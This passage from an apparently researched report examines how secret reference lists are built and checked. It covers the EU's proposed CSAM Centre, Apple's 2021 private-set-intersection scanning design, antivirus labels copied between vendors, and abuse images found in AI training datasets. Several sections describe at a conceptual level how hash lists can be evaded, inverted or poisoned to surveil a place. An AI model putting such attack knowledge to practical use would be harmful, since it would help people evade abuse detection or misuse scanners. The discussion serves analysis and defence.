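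Assessment by national authorities would slow additions to the EU database. When a company reported new material, the authorities would generally have a month to assess it and submit it to the Centre, or two months in complex cases. A company could hash the same picture for its own use within minutes. The database would therefore work better for material that circulates for years than for a video that has just started to spread.

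It would also give one agency great influence. A mistake by one national authority could reach companies across the continent. People who don't trust governments with such lists would have reason to want outside audits. But a public body with legal duties is easier to hold to account than a private curator whose procedures are secret.

The regulation is still a proposal in December 2026. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in November 2023, and the member states' governments in the Council agreed on theirs two years later. The Council dropped the most disputed part of the Commission's plan, which would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, but it kept the EU Centre. Parliament and the Council must approve the same text before the EU can set up the Centre. Until then, European companies will keep relying on their own image banks and on curators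 such as the IWF and NCMEC.

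## Apple's scanning plan and cryptographic proof of where a list came from

The proposed EU Centre would rely on national authorities to judge each picture. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material while uploading them to iCloud Photos, its storage service. The plan did not depend on any single country, because Apple would use an entry in the reference list only if child safety organisations under two different governments had both supplied it.

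Apple dropped the plan before launch, but the debate over it led cryptographers to ask what the public could verify about a list it must not see. A company can prove who approved a secret list and that every phone has the same one, but not that the approvers judged the pictures well.

### Why the lists are secret

People who distribute abuse material could use a published hash list to find out which of their files a scanner would catch, then alter those files until they no longer matched. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, gives this as one of two main reasons why companies keep blocklists on their own servers. The other is that servers have more computing power. Signal, a messaging app, publishes almost all its code but keeps its spam filter closed because spammers would read it and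 adapt.

A published list could also help someone frame an innocent person. An attacker who knew the hashes could make a harmless-looking picture that matched one and send it to the victim.

The hash itself may also reveal something about the picture. Software trained on many pictures and their hashes can try to reconstruct an unknown picture from its hash alone. It can recover only part of the picture, because a few hundred bits cannot hold much detail, and the software fills in the rest with whatever is typical. But if the picture shows abuse, even a rough likeness could harm the victim.

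Researchers disagree about how well this works. Thomas and colleagues cite several demonstrations that it is possible. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested three widely used hashes, including PhotoDNA and PDQ, and found them considerably more resistant than earlier work had suggested. A curator cannot recall a list after publishing it, so keeping it secret seems sensible while the question is open.

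### How a phone can search a list it cannot read

Apple needed to put the list on every iPhone without letting anyone extract the hashes. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple planned to do this. The method uses points on an elliptic curve, which software can add together or multiply by a whole number. Multiplying a point is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the multiplier from the result.

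Leaving out some details, a single comparison works like this:

1. Apple chooses a secret number *α*. It converts each hash *x* on the list into a point *H(x)* and puts the multiplied point *αH(x)* in a table. It also publishes *L* = *αG*, where *G* is a fixed point that everybody knows.
2. Every phone receives the same table. The points look random to anyone who does not know *α*, so the phone learns only the size of the list.
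3. When a user uploads a photograph with hash *y*, the phone finds the place in the table where *y* would be if it were listed, and takes the point *P* from there.
4. The phone picks two random numbers, *β* and *γ*, and calculates *Q* = *βH(y)* + *γG* and *S* = *βP* + *γL*. It encrypts some information about the photograph with a key made from *S*, and sends Apple the encrypted package together with *Q*.
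5. Apple multiplies *Q* by *α*, which gives *βαH(y)* + *γL*. If the photograph is on the list, *P* equals *αH(y)*, so Apple's result equals *S* and opens the package. Otherwise Apple gets a useless key.

The phone never receives the result of checking the photograph against the list. If it did, people could test files one by one to discover what the list contained.

A further layer of encryption would have stopped Apple from seeing any photograph until the account passed a threshold number of matches, which Apple expected to set at 30. Software would then have compared low-resolution copies of the matching photographs with the list again, using a different perceptual hash. If they still matched, Apple's staff would have looked at them before closing the account and reporting it to NCMEC.

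Apple (2021) wanted each account's chance of a false flag to be below one in a trillion. It found three false matches when it compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's hashes, but to be safe it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photographs would have one false match on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of that person having 30 would be less than 1 in 10³².

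False matches may not be independent, because one person's library can contain hundreds of similar pictures. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) found that Apple's hash produces false matches between different human faces far more easily than its length would suggest.

Apple's calculation also leaves out cases where the software correctly matches a picture that should never have been listed. The threshold gives some protection here too, since a single wrong entry would usually produce only one match per account. But if a user had saved the same picture many times, the encryption scheme could count each copy separately. Bhowmick and colleagues left that problem to a mechanism outside the scheme.

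### Apple's checks on the list

Apple published its security analysis on 13 August 2021 in response to fears that governments would use the scanner for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Like other companies, Apple would have received only hashes from the child safety organisations, so in the analysis it assumed that a curator's list might include hashes of harmless pictures, either by mistake or because someone had coerced the curator.

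Apple's main protection was the two-government rule, which would keep only the hashes listed by at least two organisations under different governments. Apple would discard a hash listed by several organisations if they were all in the same country.

Apple also planned to publish a root hash, a fingerprint of the finished list, for each version of its operating system. Users could have compared it with the one in their phone's settings. Since Apple sends the same operating system to everyone, it could not easily have given a suspect a different list.

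Outside auditors could have visited Apple to confirm that the list contained only the overlap between the curators' lists, without needing to see any pictures or raw hashes. Each curator would have vouched for the list it had sent, and Apple would have proved to the auditors that it had combined and encrypted the lists correctly.

These checks are good at detecting tampering by Apple but much less useful for finding the curators' mistakes. Two phones that show the same fingerprint have the same list, but that list may contain a wrong entry. The auditors would have checked how Apple combined the lists, whereas Concentrix's moderators looked at the files behind NCMEC's list.

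The two-government rule could also have discarded correct entries. Two organisations may hold slightly different copies of the same picture, and if the copies' hashes differ by even one bit, software that looks for identical hashes will treat them as separate entries.

### When two lists share a mistake

The two-government rule works well if the organisations make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two organisations each review the same 10 million harmless pictures, and each wrongly adds one in 100,000 to its list, at random. Each list then has about 100 wrong entries. The expected number of pictures on both lists is 10,000,000 × (1/100,000)², or 0.001, so there is about a one in a thousand chance that any harmless picture is on both.

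Now suppose the mistakes concern difficult pictures. The 10 million include 200 pictures of adults who look very young, and each organisation wrongly approves half of them. Each list again has 100 wrong entries, but this time about 50 of them are on both lists.

The organisations might also import entries from the same source without checking them again. If that source has 60 wrong entries, all 60 will be on both lists.

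| Cause of the mistakes | Wrong entries on each list | Expected number on both |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 100 | 0.001 |
| Pictures that mislead both organisations | 100 | 50 |
| 60 imported from one source, 40 random slips | 100 | About 60 |

The lists have the same entry error rate in all three cases, so measuring each list's errors separately would not show whether the rule worked. An auditor would have to look at the wrong entries the lists share.

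Apple required the organisations to submit entries independently, but by its own account it could not inspect how they produced their hashes. Curators exchange material. For example, NCMEC compares files with INTERPOL's database, and the IWF exchanges data with the British police. They may still review each other's entries, but a company that receives two identical hashes can't tell whether both organisations judged the picture or one copied the other.

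A provenance record could settle this by stating where each organisation got the picture and whether its own staff had reviewed it. Apple could then have counted independent reviews instead of copies of a hash. This would matter most if someone tried to poison the lists, because getting a false entry into a shared source could be enough to put it on both lists.

### Why critics were not satisfied

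Many of Apple's critics would have objected to the plan even if the list had been accurate. Abelson and colleagues argued that once phones could search for abuse images, governments would press companies to search for other things. They pointed out that the European Union, Britain and Australia already had laws that let them order a company to redirect its scanning. Apple promised to refuse such requests, but its two-government rule was a company policy that a later law or software update could have removed.

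Critics also expected intelligence services to target the curators. Abelson and colleagues wrote that governments would have "an enormous incentive" to subvert them, especially if the list was secret. Governments might bribe or pressure an employee, or break into the organisation's computers. Everyone with a scanner on their phone would depend on people they had never heard of, including those who supplied pictures to the curators.

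Apple's rule requiring two governments helps only if those governments do not cooperate. Abelson and colleagues note that American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to much of the world. They cite it as an example of a compromised supplier, but it also shows that two governments can jointly run the kind of operation Apple's rule was meant to prevent.

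Apple's best reply was that its staff would look at the pictures. A reviewer who saw 30 photographs of a demonstration would refer the matter to Apple's engineers instead of reporting the user. Apple concluded that secretly adding harmless pictures to the list would have "no effect" unless somebody also coerced the reviewers.

That is a fairly strong answer to the fear of false reports, but it is overstated. Before clearing an account, Apple's reviewer would already have seen low-resolution copies of someone's lawful private photographs. The reviewers would also have worked for the company that the government was pressing to change the list.

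Apple paused the rollout after the criticism and later abandoned the plan. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* now describes a different feature, which warns children about nudity in pictures they receive or try to send. The phone analyses the picture and does not report the result to anyone. The feature doesn't use a list of known images, so it avoids the argument over who controls one, but it still depends on Apple having chosen suitable training examples.

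### Adding entries to watch a place

The fear of surveillance was largely hypothetical in 2021. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) experimentally tested one version of it, the fear that someone who could add entries to a scanner's list could use other people's phones to watch a particular place.

Their example was a room in an art gallery where visitors take photographs. The attacker could be a government, a police force or an employee of the company that runs the scanner. The attacker would get entries onto the list that made the scanner flag photographs of the room, and could then see who was there. Like the altered pictures that Abelson and colleagues described, these entries would come from files that looked illegal to the curator's reviewers, so careful review would not keep them out.

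Hooda and colleagues tested the attack on both PDQ and Apple's hash. It achieved surveillance rates above 40% when the attacker's entries made up 5% of the list. They also found that scanners better at recognising altered copies of illegal pictures were easier to misuse in this way, so a company that loosens its matching to catch more abuse also makes surveillance easier.

The 5% figure is hard to apply to a real list, because the number of false entries an attacker needs probably depends more on how much photographs of the place vary than on the length of the list. Five percent of the 538,922 files that Concentrix checked would be about 27,000 false entries, which seems like a lot to add unnoticed. An attacker might need far fewer, since a few thousand entries could be a large share of a small test list but a tiny share of a real one.

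Hooda and colleagues used ordinary pictures in place of illegal ones, which they could not lawfully experiment with. They also assumed that the attacker would receive the photographs that matched. This is reasonable if the scanner reports every match to a government agency, or if the attacker works for the company and can see the matches.

Apple's design would have been harder to misuse than the scanner in the experiment. An attacker would have needed entries on lists under two governments, 30 matches from the same account and a way past the second hash. A visitor who took five pictures of a painting would not have reached the threshold. But a company could change most of these obstacles because they are settings or procedures, so the experiment is better evidence about scanners in general than about the one Apple proposed.

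### What a company can prove about a secret list

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* suggests using a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the list's entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root, so a curator can publish the root to commit to a particular version of the list without revealing what is on it.

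A Merkle tree also makes it quick to check a single entry. To prove that an entry belongs to a list of a million, a company needs to supply only about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The person checking combines them with the entry and sees whether the result equals the published root.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* also proposes tying every search to the published root, so that the search fails if anyone has changed the list. Outside auditors would confirm that the list contained only abuse images. The proposal assumes that child protection charities around the world could agree on a single list, which would be difficult because national laws differ so much.

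In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three proofs that the public could check without seeing the list. They describe the methods as practical, efficient and compatible with existing scanners of this type, so people would likely have to do most of the remaining work.

**Approval by named groups.** The public can verify that particular outside groups have approved the set of hashes. The groups usually show their approval with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A signature is valid only for the exact list that the group signed, so a company that adds even one entry needs a new signature.

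This takes little computing, but a group's approval is meaningful only if the group gets legal permission to examine the pictures, examines them, and does so again whenever the list grows. The public still has to trust each group's judgement and trust that the groups worked independently.

A company can prove that a given lawful picture is not on the list. With a table like Apple's, it could publish the point *αH(z)*, where *z* is the picture's hash, and prove that it had used the same secret *α* as in the rest of the table. Anyone could then check that the point is missing from the places where it would be if the picture were listed. The proof would reveal nothing about the other entries.

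This would help a newspaper or a protest movement that suspected censorship. People who had shared the cartoon about the Colombian police, for instance, could have asked for proof that its hash was not on a list. Such requests could also expose some poisoned entries that every reviewer had approved. If an attacker had altered an illegal picture so that it shared the cartoon's hash, the company could not have proved that the hash was absent.

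The company could not offer this service for every file, because people with abuse images would use it to find out which ones they could share without being detected. So somebody has to decide which pictures are lawful enough to ask about. Each proof also covers only one hash, so a cropped copy may need another proof. Nobody can ask in advance about photographs that gallery visitors have not yet taken.

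**Later notice of a false match.** A user whose harmless picture matched the list eventually learns about it and can complain. Repeated notices about the same picture could also reveal a wrong entry that no auditor had found. Delaying the notice presumably gives the company time to investigate, but the user can't object in the meantime.

The notices still depend on someone recognising that a match was false. If a government had added a political picture and pressed the reviewers to treat it as illegal, the company might record the match as correct and announce nothing. The notices would therefore reveal honest mistakes much more reliably than a conspiracy between the curator and the reviewers.

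Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the hash set or the software that uses it. Their proofs would make some kinds of cheating detectable, which is more than most users of secret lists have today.

### Blocklists that users can contest

Thomas and colleagues instead designed a blocklist that protects the user rather than reporting on them. An app checks whether a file or web address is on a secret list of harmful items. The app may then block the item or show a warning, but the company that runs the list does not learn what the user looked up. The design could cover phishing links and malware as well as abuse images.

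| | Apple's plan | Google's design |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Perceptual hashes, which also find altered copies | Cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies |
| Who learns of a match | Apple, once the account passes the threshold | The user's app |
| What follows | Review by staff and possibly a report | A block or a warning |
| Evidence of an entry's origin | Auditors check the overlap between curators' lists | The app checks the curator's signature |
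| Evidence that everyone has the same list | A published fingerprint | A Merkle proof for the entry |
| Who can question an entry | Apple's reviewers, who refer odd matches to engineers | The user, who can show the proof to anyone |

The signatures make each entry traceable to the curator that supplied it. With Apple's method, a user could have learned that the list came from several organisations, but not which one supplied the entry that matched a photograph. Google's design also lets an auditor reconstruct every past and present entry, so a curator could not add an entry briefly and then erase the evidence.

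Thomas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of auditor. One kind would have privileged access to the list and the original harmful files, so they could judge whether entries were correct. The other, which includes judges and journalists, would see only what a user chose to show them. If an app blocked a lawful document, the user could give a journalist the document and the app's proof. The journalist could then verify that the entry was real and see which curator had signed it, without the company's cooperation.

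Cryptographic hashes make it practically impossible for an attacker to create a harmless file that matches an existing entry. This rules out the altered pictures that Hooda and colleagues' attack depends on. But the blocklist also misses every altered copy of a listed file. That is a serious weakness for abuse images, and a distributor would learn from the app's warning exactly which files to change.

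The design has been tested only as a proposal, and Thomas and colleagues took no position on whether anyone should adopt it. They built two versions, one faster and one that needs less storage, and found both practical to run. Neither version stops a user from modifying the app to skip the check.

Both versions also leave a curator able to add a harmless item. Thomas and colleagues assume that curators may cheat but do not want to be caught, so the design relies on users to expose false entries. This could work well for phishing links, because the owner of a wrongly blocked website has good reason to complain publicly. It would work less well for intimate pictures, since few people would want to show a journalist a private photograph to prove that the blocklist was wrong.

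## Malware labels copied between antivirus companies

Apple planned to trust an entry if organisations under two governments had both supplied it. Researchers who build malware detectors often rely on agreement too. They look up a file's verdicts from dozens of antivirus products and label it malicious if enough products flag it. But antivirus companies can see one another's verdicts and have sometimes copied them, so ten products may flag a file that only one company has examined.

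### How a verdict becomes a label

Most of this sharing goes through scanning services, of which Google's VirusTotal is the best known. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports that VirusTotal checks its database for each uploaded file's cryptographic hash and forwards new files to 71 security companies. VirusTotal stores the companies' verdicts, which other people can then look up.

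VirusTotal also sends files to companies whose scanners may have missed them, according to *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a WeLiveSecurity post by the antivirus company ESET. A company can therefore learn which files its rivals flag but it does not.

Antivirus companies have good reason to share their verdicts. Millions of new malware samples appear each month, and a person can take hours to analyse one (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*). A rival's verdict helps an analyst decide what to look at first. Sharing becomes a problem when a company adopts the verdict without looking at the file.

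Researchers then use the verdicts as training labels. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. In 50 of them, researchers treated a file as malicious if even one antivirus product flagged it. In 104, they checked the verdicts only once, although verdicts often change.

Newer datasets tend to be labelled more carefully. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of Android apps, comes with eight sets of labels and compares classifiers trained on each to see which set works best. The sets differ in how many detections an app needs to count as malicious, from one to eight. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) labels 3.2 million files. It counts a file as malicious if at least five products with no known relationship flagged it, and as benign if no product had flagged it after a second scan at least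 30 days later. It excludes files that fall in between.

### The 2010 experiment

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky wanted to show journalists how a wrong verdict could spread. A German computer magazine had already tried this with one harmless file, which Kaspersky agreed to flag as malicious. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it too. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, on Kaspersky's own research site, explains how the company repeated the test with more files:

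1. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files.
2. It made its own product flag ten of them as malicious.
3. Over the next few days it repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal.
4. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten of the falsely labelled files. As many as 14 other companies were involved.

The other ten files could have served as a control, but Kaspersky did not report how many products flagged them. If none did, the false labels almost certainly caused the detections, but if several did, the files themselves may have looked suspicious. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious features) probably explained some of the results.

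A similar test by Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, shows why the missing control matters. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small modifications. Seven products flagged them almost immediately, and half of the products did within a week, although Dr.Web never had. Harmless files can evidently trigger false alarms without anyone planting a label, though the increase over the week may have come from companies copying the first seven.

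ESET, whose product had flagged none of Kaspersky's files, thought the experiment proved less than it seemed to. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files, which suggests they weren't automatically copying every Kaspersky verdict. ESET also reported that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same software tools as the test files, and suggested that Kaspersky's false labels might have led someone to write a rule against everything made with those tools.

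The two companies soon published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, in which they said they agreed on all the major points. They also noted that VirusTotal's operator at the time had never endorsed using the service to validate samples.

Kaspersky blamed product tests for encouraging companies to copy each other's labels. Testers with hundreds of thousands of samples could not check them all, so they often assumed that a file was malicious if several products flagged it. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file that others had flagged then lost points. Kaspersky admitted that other companies' verdicts had influenced its own detections too.

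False alarms from different antivirus products sometimes show signs of a common source. When AV-Comparatives (2013), a testing organisation, scanned a collection of clean files, Fortinet's product flagged part of an Acer software package as "W32/Agent.TQKO!tr", and Kaspersky's flagged part of an Acer package as "Trojan.Win32.Agent.tqko". Two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same four letters by chance, though the names don't show which company copied the other, or whether both used a third source.

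### The 2015 allegations

Five years after the experiment, Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two anonymous former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had spent more than ten years secretly tricking competitors' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. They said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software.

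The former employees said that engineers added malicious code to copies of common programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. The aim was to make rivals' products flag the altered copy and then the original, because the two looked similar.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said the 2010 experiment was a one-time test that it had made public, and that the company had been a victim of similar attacks. Eugene Kaspersky wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that the company's lab had received several dozen altered copies of legitimate programs. In November 2012 the company's products began to flag genuine files from the gaming platform Steam, the Russian company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging service QQ.

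Other companies had also seen such files. In March 2013 Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's antimalware research, told Reuters that someone had inserted bad code into a copy of the printer code. His team later found thousands of good files altered in the same way. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG described about four waves of bad samples a year until early 2013.

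It is well established that somebody was planting altered files, but the claim that Kaspersky did it rests on two anonymous sources. The sources would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers. When antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013, they considered whether a rival company or an unknown criminal group was responsible, but did not reach a conclusion.

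These attacks could work without anyone copying a label. As with the altered pictures that Abelson and colleagues described, careful review could still let the files in, because the files contained malicious code. Kaspersky said it had evaluated the altered files before storing them, so Sharov's claim that a company that analyses every file itself "will never be fooled like this" seems too optimistic.

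### Ten labels, one judgement

A hypothetical example shows how much copying can matter. Suppose a researcher scans 10,000 suspicious files, 100 of them malicious, with ten antivirus products. A product that doesn't copy other products' labels flags 90% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones. The researcher labels a file malicious if at least five products flag it.

| How the products decide | Malicious files labelled malicious | Harmless files labelled malicious |
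|---|---|---|
| All ten judge independently | 100 | Fewer than 1 |
| One judges and nine copy it | 90 | 495 |

In the second case, 585 files have ten labels each, but only 90 of the files (15%) are malicious. The share would be the same if the researcher had used only the first product, so the nine copied labels add no evidence. Raising the threshold to require all ten products to agree wouldn't help, because the researcher would get the same 585 files.

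Before any product has scanned a file, the odds that it is malicious are 1 to 99. Each independent label multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, while a copied label leaves them unchanged. One independent label therefore raises the probability to about 15%, two to 77% and three to 98%.

Real products fall somewhere between these extremes, and they can share mistakes without copying. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) packed WinRAR, a popular and harmless program, by compressing and encrypting it inside another program. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 products flagged the result. Malware authors often pack their files, so many products were probably reacting to the packing. Even a rule that requires five unrelated products to agree could have labelled WinRAR malicious.

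A classifier trained on such labels learns to repeat the mistake. If researchers also test the classifier on labels made in the same way, the test will score the mistake as correct. If a company then adds the classifier to its VirusTotal scanner, the next dataset may count it as one more product that gives the same label.

### How much copying remains

Zhu and colleagues had 65 products scan more than 14,000 files every day for over a year. They looked at which products changed their verdicts to match others and concluded that copying was widespread in the industry.

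Joyce, Raff and Nicholas studied 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. They found that direct links between antivirus products, such as copying, licensing or common ownership, could account for about 60% of the agreement between products, and that this share rose over the decade. The 60% figure is not an estimate of how many labels were copied, since two good products will often agree because both are right.

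More recent papers still describe copying as a problem. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for naming malware families, lists copying among the main reasons products' verdicts are correlated. Galloway and colleagues warn that companies reshare labels so often that they can create an "illusion of consensus".

The researchers' own experiment traced files rather than labels. They sent harmless but suspicious-looking test programs to 30 security companies and services. Each time someone ran a program, it contacted a unique web address, so the researchers could follow it from one company to the next. Antivirus companies generally received more than they passed on. Four central organisations redistributed much of the material, so a mistake at one of them could spread widely.

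One of their results suggests that companies do not copy everything. On average, 27.5 products flagged a test program, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted. If products automatically copied every verdict, many more would probably have flagged the address.

There seems to be no current estimate of what share of malware labels are copied. Someone could get one by repeating Kaspersky's experiment and reporting the results for the unlabelled files.

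### Counting sources instead of labels

One remedy is to count related products as one vote. ClarAVy does this when products that share an owner, a detection engine or a data agreement give the same answer, and *EMBER2024*'s requirement of five unrelated products works similarly. In the invented example, a researcher who knew about the copying would count one vote for each of the 585 files and label none malicious. That would avoid 495 mistakes, but the researcher would have to wait for other companies to examine the 90 malicious files.

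This works only for relationships that researchers know about. Companies often announce acquisitions and licences, but they have little reason to disclose that they copy a competitor. The relationships also change, so Joyce, Raff and Nicholas recommend weights that vary over time.

Waiting before labelling a file gives antivirus companies time to correct a false alarm, but also time to copy it. Kaspersky's false labels spread in ten days. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that enough products flagged later for the files to be labelled malicious. Most are probably malware that initially escaped detection, though a label that spread by copying could produce the same pattern.

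Agreement between sources is most informative when they work separately but check for the same thing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three very different scanners on 67,453 add-ons for AI agents. Of the add-ons that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 1.31%. The scanners were looking for different kinds of risk, so a rule that required them to agree would have missed most of the malicious add-ons.

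A more direct remedy is for each company to keep a provenance record showing whether it judged a file itself or imported the verdict. Galloway and colleagues recommend adding provenance information to detection, and the Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) argues that this information could help keep threat intelligence from fragmenting along geopolitical lines. Provenance records would also help companies find labels they had copied from a source that later withdrew them.

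### Lists of known good files

Antivirus companies also keep collections of files they know to be harmless. Before releasing a new detection, a company tests it against its collection and holds the detection back if it flags any of those files. This can catch a mistake regardless of how many other companies have made it.

The collections are never complete. Sharov said Dr.Web could not gather "all the clean files in the world". A known-good list would not have stopped the false alarms in the 2010 experiment, because Kaspersky had just created the files. The false alarms over Steam and QQ began when their makers released updated versions, which a list of older files would not have contained. Software makers could help by sending new versions to antivirus companies before releasing them.

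*Fighting false positives* (Kaspersky, 2012) says checking detections against a stored collection is necessary but "nowhere near enough". The company had automated its tests and had run them every hour since 2004.

Entries on a known-good list should generally use cryptographic hashes, because a list that also accepted near copies could let through a familiar program with malicious code added. The curator also has to check each entry, since malware on the list may escape detection everywhere the list is used, much like a harmful picture in one of Meta's "ignore" banks. It makes sense to start with operating systems, printer drivers and other files found on millions of computers, where a single false alarm does the most damage.

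## Reference sets taken from the web: nude images, training data and banned words

Antivirus researchers who doubt a label can at least see which products assigned it. Large collections of pictures and text from the web often lack even that much history, because software gathered them in bulk and nobody looked at most of the items. Developers use other reference sets to clean these collections, and train classifiers and other AI models on them.

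A developer who takes reference data from the web may unknowingly hold illegal files, even if their labels are accurate. The labels can also be wrong. A list that suits its author's purpose may cause harm when someone else uses it for a different one.

### Abuse images in a nudity detector's training data

The NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosting services and pornography sites. Developers used it to train a classifier, also called NudeNet, that detects nudity. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, the dataset had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share data.

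The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined the dataset and published *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* in October 2025. The charity found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

That is about one image in 1,000. A researcher who opened 100 pictures at random would have had only a 9% chance of seeing one, which may help explain why the dataset stayed online for six years.

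404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Mark Russo, who makes mobile apps, uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Google suspended his accounts, and he could not get into them for months. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal.

Google seems to have identified the files correctly, but the person penalized had not knowingly collected the material, as with the Discord servers where criminals planted abuse imagery. A hash match doesn't show whether someone sought out one illegal picture or downloaded 700,000 pictures without examining them, so a reviewer has to look at the circumstances as well as the picture.

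### What matching can find in a scraped dataset

C3P combined image matching with manual review. It did not search for abuse images it did not already know about, so the figure of 680 is probably too low. If C3P already knew half of the abuse images in the dataset, the true number would be about twice as high, but nobody has measured that share. A classifier designed to recognise new abuse material could have found more candidates for staff to examine.

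The check also covered only minors. A dataset taken partly from social media and pornography sites may well include intimate pictures of adults who never agreed to their publication. As with the pictures people submit to StopNCII, neither matching against child abuse images nor looking at the pictures would reveal the lack of consent.

In 2023, two years earlier, a team at Stanford used a similar method on a much larger collection. LAION-5B is a public dataset of billions of images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The team compared it with databases of known abuse images, mainly using PhotoDNA. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images, some from mainstream social media sites. C3P, which helped confirm the matches, puts the number at over a thousand.

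The Stanford researchers reported matches to NCMEC without looking at any abuse content, and C3P confirmed the matches where possible. This is a good arrangement for a university, which has no legal cover to hold such images, but it made the researchers depend entirely on other people's reference sets. A child abuse hash list is much better for this than most reference sets, because NCMEC's analysts and outside auditors have checked it file by file.

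The Stanford team recommended that anyone collecting images check them against known lists or work with an organisation such as NCMEC or C3P. C3P gave similar advice after the NudeNet case and added that distributors should give users a way to report illegal content. It also wanted university ethics boards to ask where a project's data came from. A check in 2019 might have missed abuse images that C3P learned about later, so distributors should probably repeat the check periodically.

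### Why deleting a dataset does not recall a model

C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images it had identified are no longer available there. The images in LAION-5B were harder to remove because no central organisation hosted them. The Stanford team reported their web addresses so that they could be removed at the source. Neither effort affected copies that people had already downloaded.

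Trained models are even harder to withdraw, because they work without the images they were trained on. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the NudeNet dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model.

Those 50 may not be typical of the rest, but they suggest that the model spread further than the data. The researchers who used only the classifier may never have held any of the images, so a request to delete the dataset would not apply to them. They might not even know which pictures their software was trained on.

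*Lightweight Nudity Detection* offers a version of the detector that people can install on their own machines, and a demonstration that runs in a browser without sending pictures anywhere, so there is also no central server to switch off. The developer, Bedapudi, calls this version the best open-source option for detecting nudity. It is unclear whether it was trained on the same images.

Retraining the classifier without the 680 images would probably change its accuracy little. They made up about 0.1% of the dataset, and most presumably did show nudity, so they were correctly labelled for training a nudity detector. The better reason to retrain is that developers should not build tools from images of a child's abuse, however little those images contribute. The finished detector does not itself circulate the images, because it outputs only a classification of each picture it checks.

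A contaminated image generator is more worrying than a contaminated detector, because it produces pictures. As The Star explains, training on abuse material could improve a model's ability to sexualise photographs of real children or invent new ones. Developers therefore have a stronger case for withdrawing a contaminated generator, but they can't make people delete copies they have already downloaded.

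### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scanned its training data for known abuse images before using it, as the Stanford team had recommended, and reported more than a million matches to NCMEC. Nearly all of the matches were wrong, and the public misunderstood the reports for months.

The misunderstanding arose because companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's reporting form for different reasons. One company may have found a picture that an AI model made, while another may have found a photograph of a real child in its training data. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, of which 380,000 came from Amazon.

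Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed in January that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out that at least 78% of the reports with that box ticked therefore involved no AI-generated abuse images. She asked NCMEC to replace the single box with more specific options.

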